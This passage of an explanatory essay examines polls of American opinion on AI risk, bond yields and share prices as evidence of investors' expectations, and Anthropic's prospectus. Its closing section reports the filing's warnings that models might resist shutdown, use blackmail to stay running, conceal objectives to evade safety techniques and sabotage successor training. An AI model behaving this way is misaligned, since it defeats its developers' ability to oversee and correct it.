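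Cygnal's respondents also had strong opinions about AI, though it hadn't decided their votes. Asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Regulating AI may therefore please many voters, even though few would vote against a politician for ignoring it.

### Prompted and unprompted answers

A prompted survey question names a subject or offers a list of answers, while an unprompted one lets people answer in their own words. Prompting tends to make an issue look more important than it is in daily life, because the question brings it to mind for people who hadn't been thinking about it. Unprompted questions can make an issue look less important than it is, because people mention the first thing that comes to mind and leave out others they also care about.

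Survey answers can differ greatly depending on whether people choose from a list of reasons or give their own. In March 2026, Quinnipiac offered opponents of local data centers three possible reasons, and 72 percent chose electricity costs. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centers and let them explain any opposition in their own words. Only 10 percent mentioned utility costs, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), while 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life.

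Thirteen percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, a reason that was not on Quinnipiac's list. One person wanted AI to be better regulated and "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale. Distrust of AI accounts for some of the opposition to data centers, though people mentioned the environment about twice as often.

Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears shows how quickly an issue can rise once people are asked about it. In 2026 the university added a question about AI harming the political process, and this immediately ranked third, with 51.9 percent afraid of it. Fear of AI harming the economy ranked seventh, according to the Bangladeshi magazine Kishor Alo. Many of these people may have been uneasy about AI for years, but the survey could not show this until it included the question.

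In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities tested how wording affects poll answers by giving 2,444 US adults altered versions of other pollsters' questions. YouGov had found that 44 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction, but its question set no time limit. When Rethink Priorities set one, 9 percent thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22 percent within 50 years. The answer options also differed, so the time limit may not explain the whole gap.

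YouGov had also found that 46 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" could mean that people think extinction is likely, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. It instead asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72 percent said only a little or not at all. When asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war.

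A short description of AI may have changed the results even more. Monmouth University found that 9 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41 percent expected more harm than good. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 48 percent expected more good and 31 percent more harm. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people picture something hostile. Monmouth's poll was also smaller, came a couple of months earlier and offered fewer possible answers.

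Support for a pause in some AI research changed much less. YouGov had found between 58 and 61 percent in favor, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities told respondents that some technology leaders disagreed with a pause, and 51 percent still favored one. But support also depends on the options offered. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in Politico's September 2026 poll, 48 percent agreed that companies should pause development outright. Later that month, only 30 percent chose stopping development in Quinnipiac's poll, which also offered the option of slowing it. Most Americans seem to want AI development to slow down, but their support for any particular policy is less firm.

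### Habitual agreement and invented opinions

Some people agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, to be polite or to finish the survey. This habit, called acquiescence, inflates support in questions that ask people to agree or disagree. In May 2023, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a YouGov poll from that July in which 70 percent of voters agreed with the statement. Someone with no view on AI could easily agree with a statement that sounds so responsible.

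A pollster can check for acquiescence by giving half the respondents the opposite statement. If most people in each half agree with the version they see, many of them are agreeing out of habit. Asking people to choose between causes of extinction also avoids the problem, because no answer means saying yes. This may partly explain why so many people agree that AI risk is a priority but so few name AI as the most likely cause. The two answers are compatible, though, since a person can think nuclear war is more likely and still want governments to work on both.

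Other people make up an opinion on the spot, which researchers call a non-attitude. George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. They may have guessed what such a law would do and answered according to their general feelings about the government, so they weren't necessarily lying.

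Someone asked about superintelligence might base her answer on a film, a recent headline and her dislike of technology billionaires. Her answer would reflect her mood more than what she expects to happen. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that AI was new to most respondents and that questions about it might produce "pseudo-opinions". Some people told Yahoo's pollsters both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would become too advanced to control, which may be an example.

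Opinions about remedies can be just as vague. The magazine The Argument found that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, if AI caused some of the widespread problems they fear. Its editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that some people may imagine a basic income of $15,000 and others one of $50,000.

People might also deny expecting extinction because they are afraid of sounding unhinged. To check this, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13 percent, while 9 percent said they thought so themselves. The gap could mean that some people were hiding their fears, but it could equally mean that people are bad at guessing what others think.

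### What changes people's minds

If people hold an opinion loosely, a good argument should easily change it. Nate Soares and Greg Kestin, a physicist, tested this at a public event at Harvard, where Kestin works, on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why superintelligence could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that models trained on human writing will understand human values better. The audience asked questions at the end.

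About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after. It asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent. This overstates the change because people chose from broad ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer afterward, and six gave a lower one.

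Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. They also became much more confident in their answers. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs, though ten people are too few to show much.

This is weak support for the prediction that people become more alarmed as they learn more. Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the study, is one of the most committed proponents of that view. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience selected itself and may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates. The attendees' estimates were already high before the talk, compared with the median answer of 5 percent when a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question. The study had no control group and didn't follow up with attendees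 to see whether the change lasted.

The newcomers' average estimate rose by 12 percentage points in about an hour, so many of them can't have had a settled opinion when they arrived. An equally persuasive speaker on the other side might have lowered their estimates.

Randomized experiments deal with the problem of self-selection by randomly assigning people to read different messages. The groups should then be alike in other respects, so any sizable difference in their later answers probably comes from the message. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some people read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits.

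The headlines about catastrophe made participants in the experiment more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. This counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as biased algorithms. It also gives some support to critics like Jensen Huang who think that warnings from AI executives frighten people. But participants read headlines that they might ignore at home, and feeling more concerned straight afterwards does not show that they would vote differently in November.

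### Whether the events of summer 2026 moved opinion

The public had plenty of reasons to become more worried in the summer of 2026. The Hugging Face breach happened in July, and in September Coxon resigned and Amodei called for slower development.

It isn't clear that opinion moved much. The questions in the extinction polls differed too much to show a trend. Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on daily life in both March and late September, and pessimism had not risen. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27 percent. Many things could have caused that rise, including what people saw at their own workplaces.

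Even a sudden jump in the polls would not show whether people were reacting to the warnings or to the incidents. Politico's poll began the day after Amodei's essay appeared, five days after Coxon resigned and about two months after the breach. Amodei also cited the breach as a reason to slow down, so some people probably first heard of it through his warning. An incident can also make an earlier warning more convincing, so someone who dismissed talk of uncontrollable AI in May may have taken it seriously in August.

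Researchers could separate the effect of the breach from that of Amodei's warning by randomly assigning respondents to read about one, the other, both or neither. Asking the same question every week would also help, provided the next warning and the next incident don't come at the same time.

Most people don't dismiss the warnings as advertising. In Politico's poll, 26 percent thought AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt. Landymore concluded that the public largely believes what these leaders say, which goes a little too far because some of the other 74 percent may have had no opinion, and some may fear AI for reasons unrelated to its makers. Persily thought executives' warnings about lost jobs and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties, but this was his judgement rather than a measurement.

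A large enough shock can quickly change how much the public cares about an issue. In the month after the September 11, 2001, attacks, 46 percent of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was their top concern, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). By August 2026 less than 1 percent did. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would be unpopular but did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis will make AI a leading issue.

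The Hugging Face breach was not such a crisis for voters. In a Gallup poll from November 4 to 19, about 20 percent of U.S. adults named the cost of living or inflation as the country's most important problem, and 16 percent named the economy in general, according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*.

### Disbelief or powerlessness

One explanation for AI's low ranking is that people don't really believe in the danger. Anyone who expected AI to kill their children within ten years would surely care more about it than about the price of gasoline. Two findings fit this explanation well. The Argument found that voters who called extinction likely were hardly more inclined to prioritize AI than other voters. Rethink Priorities found that people's daily worry depended more on whether they expected AI to do harm in general than on whether they expected extinction.

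People may also believe in the danger but see nothing they can do about it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt the world was "less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may worry more about losing a job than about extinction because they can do something to prepare for it. If neither candidate has a plan for AI, voting on the issue achieves nothing. Asked how policymakers could respond to workers' fears about AI, Mamo said he didn't think anyone had a robust set of answers yet.

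The ballot measures give this explanation some support, since people voted firmly against data centers once they had the chance. But blocking a data center also protects the local water supply, so the results show little about how people would vote if the risk of extinction were the only issue.

The low priority people give a risk is weak evidence that they don't believe in it. In 2023, 42 percent of Americans thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of human extinction, and hardly anyone would call that fear insincere, yet it seldom decides American elections. Timing also matters, because a voter who thinks AI might end humanity in 50 years can sensibly vote on more immediate concerns, such as this year's rent.

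A survey experiment could help show whether people who say AI will probably cause human extinction believe it but have no way to act on it, or don't really believe it. Researchers could show voters pairs of imaginary candidates with randomly assigned positions, including whether they have a credible plan to control advanced AI. If the people who call extinction likely strongly prefer the candidate with the plan, they probably do believe in the danger and have lacked a way to act on it. AI companies would then have reason to expect much more political pressure as soon as real candidates offered such plans. If the plan makes no difference to these voters, their answers about extinction are probably weak evidence of what they expect to happen.

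## What market prices reveal about investors' expectations

Economists have tried to infer investors' expectations from asset prices because investors, unlike people answering a poll about AI, can lose a great deal of money if they misjudge the next 30 years. Long-term government bonds suit this purpose better than most assets because they pay the same whichever AI company succeeds. Their price depends largely on how much investors want to have money decades from now.

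A government bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until the government repays it. When investors want bonds less, prices fall and yields rise. The US Treasury sells some bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Their yields are a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation.

### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

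In an online essay in early 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates should rise if people expect AI to make them far richer in ten years, or to kill them. People have little reason to save while they are much poorer than they expect to become, or if they don't expect to live to spend the money. In both cases they lend less and want to borrow more, which should push the rate up.

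Economists often summarize this reasoning in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here, r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate of consumption. ρ (rho) measures how much less people value the future than the present, partly because they might not live to see it. γ (gamma) measures how strongly they want their standard of living to stay steady over time.

If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, the real interest rate is 1 + 2 = 3 percent when people expect growth of 2 percent a year, and 31 percent when they expect growth of 30 percent. Real rates never went above 5 percent in the data that Chow and colleagues used. A 5 percent chance each year that everybody dies would raise ρ, and therefore the real rate, by about 5 percentage points.

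*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for 89 countries. However, the data include no growth rates close to 30 percent.

The evidence on how the prospect of death affects people's decisions comes from individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But they were acting on a medical test result, and an investor worried about AI has only an argument to go on. An investor may find that argument convincing and still pay into a pension, in the same way that many voters who expect extinction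 still vote on the cost of living.

At the end of 2022, the US 30-year real interest rate was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues built a model in which the rate would be 2.8 percent if nobody expected transformative AI and 5.9 percent if investors saw a 45 percent chance of it by 2043. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or bond prices were badly wrong.

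The rate has risen since then. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on March 31, 2026, Halperin put it at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably explained the rise, and that AI companies' heavy borrowing was probably adding to it. He still saw no sign that bond investors shared the belief, common in San Francisco, that another industrial revolution will come within five or ten years.

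That conclusion concerns an extreme scenario, since Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that either raises world growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. Halperin said that US growth of 5 percent would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. Interest rates could therefore look normal even if investors expect AI to change the economy a great deal.

### How little a modest probability changes yields

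Interest rates are also a weak signal if investors think transformative AI is possible but unlikely. A simple calculation, not from Chow and colleagues, gives a rough upper limit on the effect on rates.

Suppose a bond makes a single payment of $1 in T years, and let p be the chance that AI has transformed the world or killed everyone by then. Assume that in either case the dollar is worthless to the bondholder, because she is dead or so rich that she doesn't need it. She will therefore pay only (1 − p) times what she would have paid if p were zero.

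A bond with a continuously compounded yield of y costs e^(−yT) dollars today, where e is about 2.718. Multiplying the price by (1 − p) therefore raises the yield by −ln(1 − p)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

| Chance of a transformed or extinct world before repayment | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 0.74 |
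| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 |

These are upper limits because a dollar would probably still be worth something in a very rich world, and the bond's price would then fall by less. The calculation also assumes that AI changes nothing else. Yields could rise further if investors expected faster growth even without a transformation, or rise less and even fall if investors feared losing their jobs and saved more.

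A 10 percent chance within 30 years thus adds at most about a third of a percentage point to the interest rate on a 30-year bond. The 30-year real rate rose about two points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Nobody could reliably detect the effect of AI among changes of that size.

The rate's rise from 1.6 to 2.75 percent between the end of 2022 and March 2026 is just as ambiguous, because we can't observe what the rate would have been without AI. If AI caused the whole rise, the formula implies that the chance investors gave to the world being transformed or humanity going extinct within 30 years rose from zero to about 29 percent. Their expectations might not have changed if AI caused none of it.

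Bonds are better evidence against a near-certain transformation. Chow and colleagues calculated that a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within five years would raise the 30-year real rate by 13 percentage points. But they assumed that the same yearly chance would continue afterward, which makes transformation almost certain within 30 years. If investors instead saw a 50 percent chance in the next five years and none after that, the 30-year yield would rise by only 2.3 points and the five-year yield by nearly 14. Short-term bonds are therefore a better test of whether investors expect transformation very soon.

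### Whether investors would correct a mistake

Chow and colleagues argue that investors have a strong incentive to correct mispriced bonds. They estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut the value of privately held US government debt by about $2 trillion, so an investor who foresaw the rise could make a large profit by betting against the bonds.

But she might never enjoy her winnings, because her bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. If AI kills everyone first, she gains nothing, and if it makes everyone rich, the extra money hardly matters. She may also have to keep the bet open for years. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off.

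Chow and colleagues reply that this matters only if AI takes over almost overnight, before other investors notice. They add that a believer can gain by borrowing, without waiting for anyone else. If she sees a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct next year and borrows $10 at no interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average.

The reply about borrowing is less convincing for ordinary people, because no bank will lend a household large sums for 30 years at the government's rate without collateral. Some people have still bet against bonds, including Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher mentioned by Chow and colleagues, who wrote that he was betting against 30-year government bonds. A bet on rising real rates placed at the end of 2022 would have been right about the direction by March 2026, but probably for reasons unrelated to AI.

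Another commenter made a more basic objection. He doubted that traders had assigned any probability to transformative AI, in which case we can't infer one from bond prices. Others answered that AI was constantly in the news and that investors had every incentive to think about it.

They wrote this only weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and professional investors have since thought about how AI affects interest rates. The bond manager PIMCO says in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that people widely expect AI to raise neutral rates, the interest rates that neither speed up nor slow the economy. PIMCO thinks AI may instead lower them for some years, by making people save more and improving expectations about public finances. But an investor can study AI's effect on savings without estimating the chance of extinction.

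Investors may also take their forecasts from economists, who have been more cautious than AI researchers. Chow and colleagues' 2023 paper cites a survey in which the median economist expected human-level machine intelligence after 2070 and the median AI researcher expected it before 2050. In another survey, 64 percent of European economists thought AI would raise global growth to between 4 and 6 percent over the next decade, and the rest expected no change. Many of the first group commented that the increase would be smaller than that. If bond investors held similar views, low interest rates would be unsurprising.

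Both surveys are from 2023 or earlier, and economists are only a rough stand-in for investors. Asking bond managers for their probabilities of growth above 30 percent and of extinction would be more informative. Their answers would help show whether they have rejected these scenarios or never thought about them.

### Bond yields around the release of new models

Another approach is to look at how yields change when investors learn something new about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this with an event study, which compares how prices move around chosen dates with how they move at other times. It examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, starting with the launch of ChatGPT and including GPT-4, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

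Bond yields fell when impressive AI models were released, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. The Ramsey rule predicts that yields will rise if such models make people expect rapid growth or extinction. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

To check whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year as in the real list, and corrected for testing many bonds at once. When they compared yields three weeks before a release with yields three weeks after it, chance would produce a result at least this extreme about 4 percent of the time. With six weeks on either side, the figure was 13 percent. A second test, which makes no assumption about how companies time their releases, gave 8 percent for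 the three-week comparison and 15 percent for the six-week one.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the fall, because unrelated events would have had to happen mainly around the releases of the more impressive models.

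Still, the sample of 30 dates is small, and 16 of them fall in 2025, so the periods around those dates overlap. Leaving out any one date makes little difference, but leaving out certain combinations of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant. Other news could also have affected the result, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. When Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, the falls around the 17 impressive releases remained significant for longer-term bonds.

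The timing is also odd, since yields began to fall two or three weeks before a release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that information leaked through some outside experts who had early access. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. A leak a week before release would explain only part of the early fall.

Neither the S&P 500 share index nor Nvidia's share price showed a lasting unusual movement. This is stranger still, because news about AI progress should matter at least as much to a company that sells AI chips as to the US Treasury. But Nvidia's share price fluctuates so much that a modest reaction would be hard to detect.

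The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered 2023 and 2024 and found that yields fell by more than 0.12 points. Andrews and Farboodi had expected important news to move yields more than usual, in either direction. Instead, yields moved about as far as usual but more often downward, which makes it harder to say that investors learned an unusual amount from the releases.

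### Why yields might fall on good news about AI

Falling yields could mean that investors found the new AI models disappointing. Using a simple model in which one typical person represents all investors, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points. Multiplied by 30 releases, these come to about 1.5 and 2.9 points.

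Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these effects may seem surprisingly large. The second is especially hard to believe, because the annual chance of an extreme outcome could fall by 2.9 points only if it had been at least 2.9 percent. A chance that high would have added nearly three points to yields, but the 30-year real rate was only 1.6 percent at the end of 2022.

Other explanations are consistent with investors being optimistic about AI. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AI automates most human labor, and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of his paper. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may move wealth toward people who own risky assets such as shares, while others may lose wages, expect to be poorer and keep buying bonds as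 safe savings.

Chow and colleagues responded to an objection about inequality by arguing that wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices, so interest rates would rise if the wealthy expected to become extremely rich and stopped saving. They also thought growth of 30 percent was impossible unless the whole economy benefited. The first reply doesn't apply to Maresca's model if the people who gain from AI mostly hold shares and the people who fear losing from it set the price of bonds. The second reply doesn't clearly apply to growth of 11 percent.

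But in an earlier model by Maresca, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), expecting AI raises interest rates before it arrives. His models can therefore produce either result, depending on what he assumes about who gains and how. This is a good reason to be cautious about inferring investors' expectations from a low interest rate or a small fall.

The rich might also lower interest rates by saving more. The economist Ricardo Caballero describes an AI boom whose gains go mainly to wealthy households, which save a larger share as they become richer. As they invest these extra savings, interest rates fall.

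Lustig, Kung and Paron also question the pessimistic reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the three economists argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around the impressive releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of this in the price of five-year insurance.

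The kind of model may also matter. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares closed models, which their makers keep private, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Andrews and Farboodi report that he found yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones. This would fit Maresca's explanation if investors expect the gains from open models to spread more widely, though the result might also come from the particular release dates.

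Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. Someone who expects more of the goods she already buys has less reason to save. But if she expects AI to produce an expensive treatment that adds 20 years to her life, she may save more to afford it. Andrews and Farboodi mention models with a growing variety of goods as another way to reconcile faster growth with flat or falling rates.

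None of these explanations clearly accounts for why yields didn't rise when a new model disappointed forecasters. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those 13 releases may have been mildly good news. They found that the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040, from a second Metaculus question, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the disappointing releases and 1.3 around the others. But almost all of the change came from releases in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was already above 95 percent by late 2023.

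### Why share prices are no clearer

Rising share prices are ambiguous evidence that investors expect AI to transform the economy. Faster growth raises the profits companies will earn, but it also raises the interest rate investors use to value those profits today, which pushes share prices down.

By a standard formula, a share whose dividends grow at a steady rate g is worth next year's dividend divided by (r − g). If dividends across the whole stock market grow as fast as the economy, and r follows the Ramsey rule with ρ at 1 percent and γ at 2, then growth of 2 percent gives an r of 5 percent, and shares are worth 33 times next year's dividend. Growth of 5 percent gives an r of 11 percent, and shares are worth about 17 times next year's dividend. If γ is 1, growth doesn't affect this multiple, and if γ is below 1, faster growth raises it.

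Economists disagree about the right value of γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, so they can't say whether expecting transformative AI should raise or lower the overall stock market. Fear of extinction would lower it, because investors get no value from their shares if they die. If some investors are optimistic about AI and others are pessimistic, the market might hardly move.

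*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that if investors expected transformative AI, share prices would rise for companies that own AI or supply what it needs, and fall for companies it can replace. But a company can make a lot of money from AI that is far from transformative, such as AI that does office work slightly more cheaply than people. Strong demand for Anthropic's shares is therefore evidence that investors expect large profits, though they could expect those without expecting the world Anthropic describes.

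Companies' spending may be more informative. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of the paper, this spending implies that the firms expect high economic growth, though with great uncertainty. The spending is evidence of what technology executives expect, and bond investors may disagree with them.

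### How quickly public information reaches prices

All these methods assume that prices reflect what people could already know. Investors sometimes work things out very quickly. Chow and colleagues cite a study by the economist Armen Alchian, who noticed that shares in lithium producers rose 461 percent after an announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, even though nobody had publicly said that the bombs used lithium.

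Commenters on their essay offered the Covid-19 pandemic as a counterexample. US shares started to crash on February 20, 2020, although some people on the same forum had been warning about the virus since late January. Another commenter defended investors, because February 21 was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Even if the critics are right, investors were about a month late to react to Covid-19, whereas bond investors, if they are wrong about transformative AI, have been wrong for years.

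DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, and said that the final training run had cost less than $6 million. It released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent on January 27, as investors worried that AI would need fewer expensive chips. By then the cost figure had been public for a month. But investors may have been reacting to R1 and the sudden popularity of DeepSeek's app, in which case the delay was closer to a week.

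In February 2026, Citrini published a widely read essay, written as a memo from June 2028, in which AI replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. Share prices fell around the time the essay was published, but David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin for the Mercatus Center, said only that the market had "allegedly" responded to it.

Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But if the essay did cause the fall, investors were reacting to an imagined account of the next two years rather than to new facts. Either they hadn't thought through a possibility that was already public, or they overreacted to a vivid description of it. Halperin wasn't convinced by the essay's economics, because money that companies save on wages still becomes somebody's income. If he is right, share prices may have been more accurate before the essay than after it.

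## What Anthropic's prospectus told investors, and how they responded

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is more direct evidence about investors than bond yields are, because the company first had to tell buyers in writing what could go wrong. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Reporters saw a version in September, and the company made the filing public on October 26.

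### What the law requires of a warning

An SEC rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires a prospectus to discuss "risk factors", the material factors that make a company's shares a speculative or risky investment. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh how likely they are against how large they would be. A company worth $1.5 trillion can't safely ignore even a 1 percent chance of losing everything, because the expected loss is $15 billion.

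Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the filing contains an untrue statement of a material fact or leaves out one that it needed to include. They generally don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also have to pay, unless they checked the filing with reasonable care. A 1995 law shields many forecasts by listed companies, but not those made in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

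Lawyers therefore tend to list too many risks. An extra paragraph takes little effort and seldom puts off a buyer, while a missing one can lead to a lawsuit if the share price falls. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary of no more than two pages when the risk section runs past 15, but it set no limit on the section's length.

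A risk factor in a prospectus is weak evidence that executives are sincere about the risk, and weaker evidence that they are right about it. The State of AI argues that Anthropic could talk about existential risk for five years with little consequence, but is legally liable for what it says in its prospectus. That liability does give Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate about its own business. But a company faces much more legal danger from leaving out a risk than from exaggerating one, and it doesn't have to say how likely the event is.

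Extinction would leave no shareholders to sue, so the legal reason to mention it comes from smaller accidents. If a runaway model did enough damage to halve the share price, shareholders' lawyers would ask why the prospectus left out dangers that Dario Amodei had described in his public essays. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published before reporters had seen a draft, called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the company's lawyers would handle it. The company had issued public warnings for years, so the lawyers could hardly leave it out, whatever the executives privately believed.

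Statements about what has already happened are more informative than statements about what could happen, because the risk of lawsuits gives lawyers a reason to admit past problems but no similar reason to invent them. In 2023, for example, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook over a filing that described misuse of users' data as a possibility when it had already occurred.

### Existential risk and its conditions

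The filing says that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the filing says this risk applies particularly if people misuse, replicate or weaponize the systems, or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. The filing also says this concern exists even "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

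These conditions make the warning sound more limited than it is, because a high degree of autonomy is part of what Anthropic hopes to sell. The September draft described a future "Powerful AI" that would outperform top human experts in nearly all intellectual fields, control robots and laboratory equipment, and run for weeks with little or no human intervention, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the AI's abilities could outpace safety.

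None of the widely quoted passages gives a probability or a date. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Evan Hubinger's estimate, which covered only the next decade, was more than 10 percent. An investor who read only the prospectus would learn that Anthropic considers extinction possible, but not whether it puts the chance at one in ten or one in a million.

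In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi says the filing downplays the danger "quite a lot". He objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats making models behave as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. His complaint is fair about extinction, but the filing is much more specific about smaller failures of control.

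### Models outside control, and who would pay

Anthropic tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. If those models acted against their developers' intentions, they could undermine that work, plant weaknesses in the training of later models or end up "operating outside of our intended controls". CBS News quotes passages in which Anthropic says a model might resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep itself running. Faults could also pass from one generation of models to the next, and Anthropic says they would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

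Two of the filing's admissions describe things that Anthropic has already seen, which makes them harder to dismiss as legal caution than the sentence about humanity. The first is that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". In the second, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the filing cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do unintentionally.

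The passage on insurance may matter more to shareholders than the one on extinction. Anthropic warns that the harm from a catastrophic incident would be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. The company would have to pay for uninsured harm itself, and shareholders could lose their whole investment.

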